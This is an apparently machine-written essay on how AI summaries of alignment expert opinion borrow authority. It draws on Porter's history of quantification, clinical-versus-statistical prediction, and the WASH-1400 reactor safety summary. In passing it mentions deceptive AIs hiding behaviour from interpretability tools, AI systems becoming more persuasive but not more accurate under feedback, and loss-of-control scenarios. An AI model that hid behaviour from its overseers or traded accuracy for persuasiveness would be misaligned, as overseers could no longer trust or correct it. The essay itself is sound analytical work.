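# Borrowed authority in AI summaries of expert opinion on alignment and AI risk

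## What does it mean for a summary to borrow authority?

Borrowed authority is the trust readers place in a text because of features, such as citations or numbers, that do not indicate whether the text is right. AI summaries, in which a language model reports the findings of a body of research or the views of a group of experts, contain many such features. Researchers increasingly use these summaries to learn what experts think about AI safety, where experts disagree about most of the large questions.

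Suppose a researcher asks an AI tool whether most alignment researchers expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to keep catching deception in systems much stronger than today's. The tool returns two pages that open with "Yes". The prose is fluent, and all twelve citations lead to real papers. The researcher is short of time and writes in a grant proposal that most experts expect interpretability to scale.

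A real poll on a closely related question does not support that sentence. In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on building compassion into AI systems, asked 14 researchers whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports their answers on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The average was +0.4 with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the answers centred near neutral and varied widely. One researcher expected trouble only under strong training pressure, or if the AI had a lot of influence over training. Another expected a cat-and-mouse game.

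CaML also asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, about the statement, and 84% of those who voted agreed that deceptive AIs will manage to hide. A tool that found only this figure could have answered "No" just as fluently and with a valid citation, but it would have misdescribed the panel. The panel is also a weak basis for an answer. A commenter on the forum's copy of *What is the alignment community thinking* counted about five of the 14 panelists as primarily researchers of animal welfare or digital sentience.

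### Language models, alignment and AI risk

A language model is a statistical model of text. Its developers break enormous collections of human writing into words and estimate how probable long sequences of them are, so that the model can predict which word comes next. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare such models to market prices and figures for gross domestic product. All of these are "lossy", meaning that they condense detail that nobody can recover from the condensed version, such as which mine flooded when the price of copper changed. The statement that "most experts agree" likewise leaves out who dissented and why.

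A deep research tool uses a language model to search for sources over many steps and write a cited report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the design to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. The tool keeps searching and fetching until it has a pool of documents, then the trained language model generates a report from the question and those documents. Commercial and open-source tools differ in speed and citation style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) they increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

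Evidence synthesis, which combines many studies or opinions into one statement of what they show, is much older than AI summary tools, and people still do it on a large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the draft.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. Developers may set a goal that only approximates the one they want, or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

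AI risk covers misuse, malfunctions and wider social harm. The experts disagree most sharply about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

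### From the expert to the reader

An expert writes down a view. An AI tool then searches for relevant text, selects and extracts passages, combines them, and phrases the summary. The reader then decides what to believe.

Meaning can be lost before an AI summarizes anything, because experts use the same words for different things. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) put CaML's first set of questions to forum readers, and one respondent complained about the word "alignment". Some people use it to mean something elaborate and unsolved, and others to mean an AI that behaves roughly as a well-intentioned person would. A respondent to CaML's follow-up, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, wrote that definitions alone could move an answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

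The case for trusting these tools is strongest for searching. Tay argues in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that repeated searches combining keywords, matching by meaning and citation tracking are consistently better at finding relevant papers than a single search. But a search can't find what its index lacks, and Tay notes gaps in the coverage of books. Opinion about alignment poses a further difficulty because some of it is in forum threads and comments like those just described.

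The choice of which experts to summarize determines whose opinion counts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable AI systems with quite different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. A tool that draws on one cluster will give a different answer from one that draws on the other.

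The date of the sources also matters. AE Studio's earlier survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that alignment researchers generally did not think current work was on track to solve the problem. Some have since changed their minds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

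Research tools also adopt claims partly because they look authoritative. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of research tool and language model on misleading claims. The average adoption rate was 61.0% for claims presented as a paper, 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news article and 37.5% for a post. Switching from a high-authority source to a low-authority one made a smaller difference, 14.8 percentage points. If the same preference holds for sound claims, a careful forum post by an alignment researcher starts at a disadvantage against a weak preprint.

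Citations can mislead a language model even when it is not searching. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on prompts that paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Both kinds of citation raised the rate of hallucination, meaning false or invented output, compared with prompts that had no citation. The prestige of the publication venue made little difference, which seems at odds with the effect of source authority on research tools. This discrepancy may be entirely due to the different tasks in the two experiments.

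A claim extracted from a page may not match the page. Tay calls a citation "source-faithful" if the cited document contains the claim, whether or not the claim is true. Tay put the share of cited claims that meet this standard at around 80% for the best deep research tools of 2025. Even a faithful extract can drop a condition. For example, the panelist who expected trouble "only if" developers apply strong training pressure seems unconditionally pessimistic about interpretability when that clause is left out.

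When a tool combines the extracts, it often sorts them into categories. Consensus, a search engine for research papers, has a "Consensus Meter" that uses language models to label papers "yes", "no" or "possibly" on a yes/no question. Such categories can hide the most important part of a view. One statement in the poll by Brazilek and colleagues was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, replied that he expected no current approach to work at all. The organisers explained that "disagree" covered both this position and the belief that later training is enough. A count of the "disagree" votes therefore groups a deep pessimist with people who think existing methods suffice.

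Rephrasing a finding can change the impression it gives even when the new wording is accurate. For example, "The panel averaged +0.4, with a wide spread" can become "researchers lean towards agreement". The person who finally reads the summary is often in a hurry and may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. Tay's example of a typical report is ten pages long and contains 50 claims. If 80% of the citations hold up, the reader has to open all 50 to find the ten that don't.

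### Borrowed and earned authority

To tell borrowed authority from earned authority, a reader can ask whether a persuasive feature would also be there if the claim were false. The authority is borrowed if the feature would still be there, and earned if it would probably be missing.

Tay describes one way to make sure that references exist. The database gives each passage an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier. Ordinary software then swaps in the full reference and flags any identifier that matches nothing. The method works very well, but it doesn't check whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it. If all twelve citations in the researcher's answer are real, that therefore shows little more than that the tool did not invent its sources. The researcher learns more about expert opinion by opening one and finding a survey with its question, sample and distribution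 of answers, because those numbers would have been different if the experts had answered differently.

Polished writing is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it used to be. A person who wrote a well-organised, well-referenced review had usually spent weeks reading, so the polish was some evidence that they knew the subject. A language model can produce the same polish just as easily when the evidence is weak. Training can widen the gap between how persuasive an answer is and how accurate it is. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. The historian Theodore Porter argued long before language models that numbers and fixed procedures can also lend authority in this way.

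Quality scores do not remove the problem. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* grades a report on its grounding in the document pool, its consistency across those documents and its completeness as an answer to the question. None of these criteria compares the report with what experts outside the pool think, so a report built on a lopsided pool can score well on all three. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that a report can score well on overall quality while individual citations are unverifiable.

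Syntheses written by people borrow authority too. The figure of 100 experts would appear at the front of the *International AI Safety Report* even if a given paragraph were mistaken. The authority the report gets from its review process is better earned, because members of a camp that thought a paragraph false would probably have objected to it.

The likelihood ratio, which quantifies the test, is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To use it, a reader converts a starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

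Suppose the researcher began with a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that most alignment researchers expect interpretability to keep working. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the tool returns a confident, cited "yes" 90% of the time when such a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. That answer is 9 times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 27 to 7 and the probability rises to about 79%. If the tool instead returns the same "yes" 80% of the time when the claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false, the answer is only 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true. The odds then become 4.8 to 7 and the probability rises to only about 41%, even though the researcher sees the same page in both cases.

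The researcher may care less about what experts think than about whether the technique works, and the same answer is weaker evidence of that. Suppose most experts back a technique in seven of every eight cases where it will work, and in half of the cases where it will not. The better tool says "yes" 90% of the time when most experts back the technique and 10% of the time when they don't. If its answers depend on the technique only through what the experts think, it will say "yes" in 80% of the cases where the technique works (7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1) and in 50% of the cases where it does not. A "yes" is therefore 9 times as likely when most experts back the technique as when they don't, but only 1.6 times as likely when the technique works as when it doesn't.

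### Why contested claims are the hard case

If a tool gets a boiling point wrong, someone can look up the right answer, but no one can do that for a contested claim, one on which informed experts disagree and which no available test has settled. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria of success, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack them. Deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task, and a summary of expert opinion consists largely of such decisions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because a reviewer's approval of that work does not show that it is correct.

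The researcher's question has no settled answer, either about what alignment researchers think or about whether they are right. A good survey could establish what they think, but only after someone had decided who counts as an alignment researcher and what "work" means. Whether they are right depends on systems that do not exist yet. The question also concerns the area where experts are most divided. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked experts about research priorities in AI reliability and security, found that they disagreed most about implementing safety mechanisms, and less about evaluating risks. According to Transformer, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. The same article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Since either answer would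 have able defenders, a mistaken "yes" or "no" would look like another opinion rather than an error.

Science usually corrects its errors by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of physicists abandoning the luminiferous aether, the medium they had believed carried light, after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment it could come too late, because an overly optimistic safety assessment might lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error. They add that after training on human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

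*Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful about fuzzy work, despite its title. It argues that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve. Where developers cannot reliably evaluate a skill such as research taste, they can let models try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. This is a fair reply when the output is an experiment, but it helps less with a summary of opinion, because asking the same model the same question ten times mostly tests whether the model is consistent. Bowkis and colleagues are arguing about research that AI agents may do in future. They support their argument with examples of current errors but do not measure how often today's literature summaries mislead.

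## Why have numbers and fixed procedures been trusted more than expert judgement?

Long before language models existed, people trusted numbers and fixed rules because they seemed impersonal. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter asks why governments and businesses came to prefer calculation to the judgement of experienced people. He argues that much of the modern faith in numbers developed in insurance, accounting and state engineering, where experts had to justify themselves to suspicious outsiders, and that it later shaped the sciences too. The usual explanation is that other fields copied the use of numbers from physics and chemistry because it worked so well there.

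### Why experts under suspicion adopt rules

Porter argues that people accept expert judgement for as long as they trust the experts. An experienced engineer, for example, can study a river and say where the dam should go. But if a parliament, a rival agency or the public begins to suspect the engineer of doing favours or guarding a budget, citing experience no longer helps, because these outsiders doubt the engineer. A published rule helps if anybody who applied it to the same facts would get the same result, because the result then does not seem to depend on who the engineer is or what the engineer wants. In Porter's words, a decision made by the numbers "has at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal". Such decisions appeal most to unelected officials, who cannot claim a mandate from voters.

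Heavy reliance on explicit rules is therefore often a sign of a profession's political weakness. Strong professions would be expected to keep their discretion, and several did. Doctors went on diagnosing patients by personal judgement, although regulators were powerful enough to require objective measures for new drugs. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights the last chapter, on high-energy physicists. The leading researchers in that field rely on their detailed knowledge of one another's reliability, while lower-status staff do the most rule-bound technical work.

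Standardized numbers also let people compare things without local knowledge. Livingstone, in *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, gives the example of eighteenth-century Europe, where regions kept their own bushel measures and saw them as a symbol of liberty. Until states imposed common measures, a distant buyer needed local knowledge to know how much grain was on offer. Similarly, a college administrator can compare standardized grades from Boston and Seattle without knowing anything about either city. Porter, in *Theodore Porter*, a short account of his work written for his university's website, describes quantitative objectivity as the use of rules "to confine and tame the personal and subjective". He connects it to a political culture that distrusts elites and, to some extent, experts.

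Porter's explanation of why people trust numbers would hold whether or not the numbers were right. He accepts that nature and the laboratory constrain what scientists can conclude.

### Actuaries, French engineers and American dams

In nineteenth-century Britain some insurance companies collected premiums and then failed before they could pay claims. A parliamentary committee asked actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks, how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms told the committee that a standard calculation for every company would not work, because soundness depended on judgement and discretion. They thought uniform rules might yield "uniform errors". Charles Ansell, who had testified to another committee a decade earlier, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician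 fresh from university with no experience of insurance. Actuaries also argued that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly, and they proposed private understandings with regulators instead.

The actuaries got their way. They may well have been right about the limits of a formula, but they were also protecting themselves from inspection, and customers of the failed companies had good reason to want a rule.

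The engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, who built roads and bridges for the French state, were much fonder of calculation. They debated how to estimate the freight and passengers a road would carry, and they used measurement to price public works. They also helped to decide which railway projects deserved public money. But they were an elite body with a secure place in the state, so they could take a calculation into account and still make the decision themselves. They faced much less pressure than their American counterparts to follow a formula.

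The US Army Corps of Engineers, which worked on flood control and navigation, depended on Congress for money. It needed a reputation for scientific impartiality when dealing with politicians who were promoting their own projects. Cost-benefit analysis gave it a public test, under which a project would proceed only if the ratio of its benefits to its costs was above 1. The Flood Control Act of 1936 wrote a version of this test into law.

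The test leaves a lot of room for judgement. An engineer could follow it faithfully and either pass or fail the same dam, depending on the discount rate. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and prevents $600,000 of flood damage a year for 50 years. Money in the future is worth less than money now, so the engineer discounts the later savings. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the benefits are worth about $15.4 million today, the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.54, and the dam passes. At 6%, the benefits are worth about $9.5 million, the ratio falls to 0.95, and the dam fails.

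The real disputes were over how to value benefits and what to count as a cost. During the New Deal of the 1930s, the Corps fought with the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal irrigation agency. Each agency had cost-benefit analyses that suited its own mandate, and rival groups of small and large farmers manipulated them. When the railways opposed a waterway, the argument shifted from the details of the figures to the quality of the expert witnesses. Agencies responded with ever more elaborate standard methods. Porter, as quoted by Livingstone, concludes that cost-benefit analysis became a universal standard through "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust". The US government's 1975 study of reactor accidents took the same approach to a public dispute over nuclear power.

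A benefit-cost ratio of 1.54 in an official report would look just as official if the engineer had chosen the discount rate badly, so some of its authority is borrowed. Some people in these professions knew this, including the accountant Walter Wilcox, who complained in 1941 that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". But some of the ratio's authority is earned, because a hostile reader can find the 3% discount rate, replace it with 6% and publish the result.

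### Objectivity as self-restraint

The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced a similar ideal in scientific pictures. They call it mechanical objectivity, the pursuit of objectivity by following rules or instruments instead of personal judgement. Galison's *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* retells this history through atlases, the reference books of images from which scientists learned to recognise skulls, clouds, crystals or diseases of the eye.

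Eighteenth-century atlas makers studied many imperfect specimens to draw the ideal plant behind them, rather than the sunburnt, half-eaten clover outside the door. Readers relied on the insight of someone like Goethe to get it right. This worked badly once there were many scientists, because they idealised the same object in different and sometimes contradictory ways. From about the 1830s, atlas makers began to take pride in not correcting what they saw. They traced leaves or pressed them in ink, and they printed pictures of asymmetrical snowflakes. Some reproduced the yellow tint at the edge of a microscope image even though they knew the lens had caused it.

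Under mechanical objectivity, readers could trust that nobody had altered the picture to suit a theory, but the tint remained even though the picture's maker knew it was wrong and could have corrected it. Medical students also learned less about a dissected body from a blurry black-and-white photograph than from a good artist's drawing.

From the 1930s scientists came to accept that some images needed interpretation. Trained observers sorted the spectra of stars more accurately than any fixed procedure of the time, and doctors were better at telling apart the kinds of seizure in a recording of brain activity. Galison calls this skill trained judgement. Anyone could take a course in it, which set it apart from Goethe's genius. In Galison's history, scientists took up mechanical objectivity for good reasons and then limited it for other good reasons, so science did not move steadily from subjective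 judgement to objective procedure.

### When formulas predict better than experts

Even if rules spread because outsiders distrusted experts, they may still be more accurate than the experts. Psychologists have tested this since the 1920s by comparing a clinical method, in which a person weighs the information informally, with a mechanical one, in which a formula, table or program weighs it and always gives the same prediction from the same information. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, credit Paul Meehl with the crucial distinction between gathering data and combining them. The dispute is over whether a person or a mechanical procedure should combine the data, which can include an interviewer's impressions in either case.

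*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes what may be the earliest test of expert judgement against a fixed procedure. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from prisons in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable in the opinion of experts. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

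In a 1943 study, the humans had a larger advantage. College counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading interview notes, personality and aptitude scores and an eight-page personal record, and then meeting each student. The equation they were compared with used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors did about as well as the equation for women, but the equation was significantly better for men, improving the variance predicted by 8%.

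A mechanical prediction can use subjective inputs. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings, some of them highly interpretive, using weights that Wittman had assigned by judgement from earlier studies. The scale was right about 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatric staff were right about 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The staff had probably also influenced the outcome ratings, which should have raised their score.

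In a 1954 book, Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this kind and found that the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one. He scored that study for the clinicians, but it turned out to contain a statistical error. William Grove later led a review, which he and Meehl summarize, of 136 studies of health and human behaviour with 617 separate comparisons. The reviewers excluded any study in which the clinicians and the formula were tested on different people. They would also have excluded any study that gave the formula more information than the clinicians, but they found none.

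A study counted as decisive if the median difference in accuracy between the two methods was about as large as the gap between a clinician who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy, and 8 favoured the clinician. The eight had no obvious feature in common. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against the formula.

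People often say that formulas matched or beat clinicians in 128 of the 136 studies. That is accurate, but half of the 128 were near-ties. Grove and Meehl reply that a tie should count for the formula because it usually costs less, and that the clinicians had extra information in most of the studies. The 72 studies with a clear winner are better evidence, because clinicians won only eight of them and should have won about 36 if the two methods were equally good.

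Galison does not dispute these numbers, but he objects to the conclusion that mechanical procedure is what makes something scientific, and that experts who resist it are behaving unethically. He calls people who believe this "algorists". One of his examples is Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, who compared judges to baseball scouts working on instinct. A team she set up reduced more than 900 risk factors for people facing trial to the nine that predicted best. Galison counters with the stellar spectra and brain recordings, where judgement did better than rules.

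These examples weaken Meehl's case less than they seem to. Reading a brain recording mostly means extracting information from an image, and Meehl's claim was about how to use the information once it has been extracted. The procedures that failed also date from the 1930s and 1940s. Galison's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Some courts use sentencing algorithms that are trade secrets, so a defendant cannot find out why one person got five years and another ten for the same crime. Galison recalls that just after the Second World War the film manufacturers Kodak and Ilford perfected a film for recording the tracks of elementary particles. Physicists were delighted until the companies refused to disclose its composition, because without that information they could never be completely confident that they understood what they were photographing.

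The formulas earned their authority because somebody recorded each prediction, waited to see whether the man broke parole or the student passed, and counted how many predictions were right. Without that count, Burgess's 21 factors would have been only an untested list. Nobody can yet test predictions this way when they concern whether a given alignment technique will work on systems far stronger than today's.

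### Who sees the uncertainty?

How much people doubt a piece of knowledge also depends on their relationship to it. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998) proposes a curve to describe this, replacing what he calls the oversimplified view that the people who build a technology trust it most and those who know little about it fear it.

The certainty trough is the dip in the middle of a graph that plots perceived uncertainty about a technology against people's distance from the making of the knowledge. Uncertainty is fairly high among the makers, who remember the failed tests and doubtful assumptions. It is lowest among people who are committed to the technology and rely on it but did not produce the knowledge themselves. It is highest among people who oppose the technology or have backed a rival.

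MacKenzie developed the idea in research on the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) gives the example of Barry Goldwater, who wanted the United States to rely more on bombers and made the missiles' doubtful accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. The post argues against the graph that Goldwater and the officers whose branch of the military flew the bombers had doubts because of their politics, and were no further from the tests than an ordinary voter. This seems right, because the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with allegiance to it, and a person could be near the work and hostile to it, or far away and indifferent.

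Myanna Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) raises a more serious difficulty for MacKenzie's curve, which implies that makers are the best judges of accuracy. Lahsen observed and interviewed scientists who build general circulation models, the computer simulations used to project climate change, and the atmospheric scientists who deal with them. She found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify what was wrong with their models. Makers and users were also hard to tell apart, because work at many sites goes into one model. Asking the developers is therefore not always a reliable way to learn a model's faults, though her finding concerns only some users some of the time and does not reverse the curve.

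The trough suggests that a reader who relies on an AI summary and took no part in the research will see too little uncertainty in it. Experiments on readers' trust can test this. It is harder to say who the summary's makers are. The 14 researchers in CaML's poll on interpretability know how tentative their answers were, but they do not know which of their remarks a tool will select. The tool's developers know its usual failings but may know little about interpretability. The reader also helped shape the answer by writing the question. As with Lahsen's climate models, the work happens in several places, and no one person has a maker's knowledge of the whole. A reader who wants to hear the makers' doubts therefore has to ask at least two groups.

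### Where the comparison with AI summaries fails

An AI summary looks much like the cost-benefit analyses that people found persuasive. It has a standard format and an even tone, and the tool that produced it has no career in alignment to protect. A reader who knows that AI experts fall into opposed camps might turn to a machine to avoid having to trust either side, which is also why Congress wanted a ratio. The summary also lets someone outside the field use the opinions of people they have never met, much as a standard bushel helped a distant grain buyer.

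Porter's account of why rules spread fits AI summaries less well. Outsiders pressed American engineers to show how they reached their decisions, and the engineers gave up some discretion in return for trust. No legislature demanded AI summaries from alignment researchers. Readers chose to use them, probably more for speed than because they distrusted the researchers, and the tools' developers did not have to give up any discretion to win them over.

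The most serious difference is that AI summaries are harder to inspect. The Bureau of Reclamation could find an assumption it disliked in an analysis by the Corps, change it and show Congress a different ratio. A reader of an AI summary can open the papers it cites, but usually cannot find out why the tool left out other papers or why it wrote "most researchers" rather than "some". No line in the program corresponds to the 3%. Researchers needed an experiment to discover that these tools favour claims presented as papers, because no developer had written this down as a rule.

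*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) describes a similar change in how institutions classify people. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, many of them poor and Black. This was openly unjust, and anyone could see it on a map and organise against it. Credit scores replaced the map with an individual calculation that was harder to contest. Lenders that use machine learning may now draw on signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. People can resist a category or argue about its boundaries when they know it exists, but even specialists often cannot explain how a system they designed arrives at its categories.

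Farrell and Fourcade write about systems that sort people. A summary that sorts opinions does less direct harm, but the experts in it are in a comparable position. An alignment researcher whose view a tool has filed under "optimistic" will probably never learn of it. But a commenter could question the make-up of the panel in CaML's poll, because CaML had published who was on it.

Farrell and Fourcade also point out that companies' business priorities determine what the algorithms behind search engines and social media maximise. These systems still look disinterested because they appear to pass on what the crowd knows, with nobody in charge. A company that sells AI summaries likewise has reason to want answers that satisfy customers, and a reader cannot tell from a summary how much this has shaped it.

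An opponent cannot count on repeating the procedure either. Grove and Meehl call a prediction mechanical only if the method gives precisely reproducible results. Commercial AI tools generally choose their words partly at random, search a web that keeps changing, and run on models that their developers regularly replace, so the same question can get a different answer next month. In this respect an AI summary resembles the clinician more than the formula. It combines many considerations in a way that nobody has written down, then presents the result in the style of an impersonal report. Meehl's findings therefore do not automatically apply to an AI summary, even though a computer wrote it.

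Human reviewers are opaque too, since nobody can look inside an expert's head to find out why a review article leaves out a paper. But other experts can ask the reviewer, and a poor answer can damage the reviewer's reputation. The actuaries who told Parliament to rely on their judgement at least had to appear in person and take questions. A user can also ask a language model why it left out a paper, but the reply is newly generated text that may not describe the actual cause.

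Developers could make AI summaries more like Wittman's scale. A language model would rate each expert's statement against published criteria, much as the psychiatric staff rated their patients. Ordinary software would then combine the ratings using fixed, published weights. A critic could check individual ratings, change a weight and run the calculation again. The ratings could still be wrong, but people could argue about them as the Corps and the Bureau argued about dams. Researchers could also compare the results with a good survey of the same experts, which would show how well the method reports what they think, though not whether they are right.

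Even then, the Victorian actuaries' warning about uniform errors would apply. Ten human reviewers who each rely on their own judgement will probably make somewhat different mistakes, which a reader may notice by comparing their reviews. If thousands of researchers ask the same few language models, a mistake in how those models handle alignment research could appear in all of their summaries.

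## What happened when a summary of nuclear risk was trusted too much?

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, which estimated how likely serious accidents at nuclear power plants were and how much harm they would do. The study took about 60 people three years. It had a long Main Report, eleven technical appendices and a 12-page Executive Summary, which was by far the most widely read part. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary but kept the study's method, which regulators still use.

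### Why officials wanted a number

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, but it had no method to calculate how likely that was. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that some experts refused to give the laboratory a probability because any figure would lend credence to the idea that somebody could calculate one.

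A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power at the time, tried to put this in context by estimating the odds of a major accident, but it published neither the update nor the estimates. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that one estimate was no more than one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, while another was one in somewhere between 100 million and 10 million billion years.

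When a senator asked for the update, the agency promised a new study instead. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, who warned in 1972 that there would be "a significant lack of precision in our final result". Before his team had calculated the risks, James Ramey, a commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, added to the plan a section comparing reactors with cars, aircraft and other everyday risks. According to Wellock, this section became the Executive Summary.

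### Fault trees and missing data

A fault tree can estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has seen. It starts from the accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Wellock reproduces an early example, a household water heater. The tank bursts if the pressure relief valve sticks and the gas stays on because the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve has failed. Suppose the relief valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck and each of the other three parts has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The chance that at least one of the three fails is about 3 in 100, so the chance of a burst tank is about 3 in 100,000.

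Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If hard water jams both the relief valve and the gas valve in one house in 10,000, the chance of a burst rises to about 13 in 100,000. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it also matters when people combine many pieces of safety evidence about an AI system.

Rasmussen's team used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system in a reactor would fail. They joined these to event trees, which trace what might happen after a first failure, such as a broken pipe. The accident that mattered most was a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts, because only this could release large amounts of radioactivity. No American commercial reactor had had a core melt in the industry's roughly 200 reactor-years of experience (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), so that record could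 only set an upper limit on the probability.

The team therefore took failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves from other industries, and used engineers' judgement where it had no data. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accept in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that such judgement can be accurate. Betting odds, for example, closely match the results of horse races over the long run. But people who set odds have seen thousands of races, and nobody had comparable experience of a reactor's pressure vessel failing.

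Some steps in the calculation were close to guesswork, though it looked mechanical and objective. For one type of reactor, the team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing was one in a trillion. If the other two rods also failed in 1% of the cases where one did, it was one in a million. The team multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

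### What the public heard

One table in the Executive Summary lists a person's yearly chance of dying in various kinds of accident. It gives 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2,000,000 for lightning and 1 in 5,000,000,000 for nuclear reactors (for someone living in the general vicinity of one). The table presents these figures in the same way, but the motor vehicle figure came from counting 55,791 deaths, while the reactor figure came from multiplying estimates for an event that nobody had seen.

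The summary did contain hedges. It stated at the start that the team had to estimate the risks because it could not measure them, and notes under the graphs gave the nuclear probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. But the table gave no range, and its heading used "fatality" where the matching table in the Main Report used "early fatality", meaning death soon after the accident. A footnote explained this restriction for the graphs but not for the table. Yet the summary's own figures for a larger accident, with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, included about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them spread over a few decades.

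A few pages after the table, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors it expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year, or about 14% over 30 years. This is consistent with the one in five billion figure, because the team expected most core melts to kill nobody, but it would have made a very different headline. Officials had thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, and Wellock writes that the results surprised even Rasmussen.

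Hendrie (1979), who chaired the Commission when it reconsidered the study, sent Congress a statement that quotes the press release at length. The release repeated the reassuring figure of one in five billion and added that nuclear plants were "about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents" than other human activities. The Executive Summary had made that comparison only for accidents that kill large numbers of people, but the release left out that condition.

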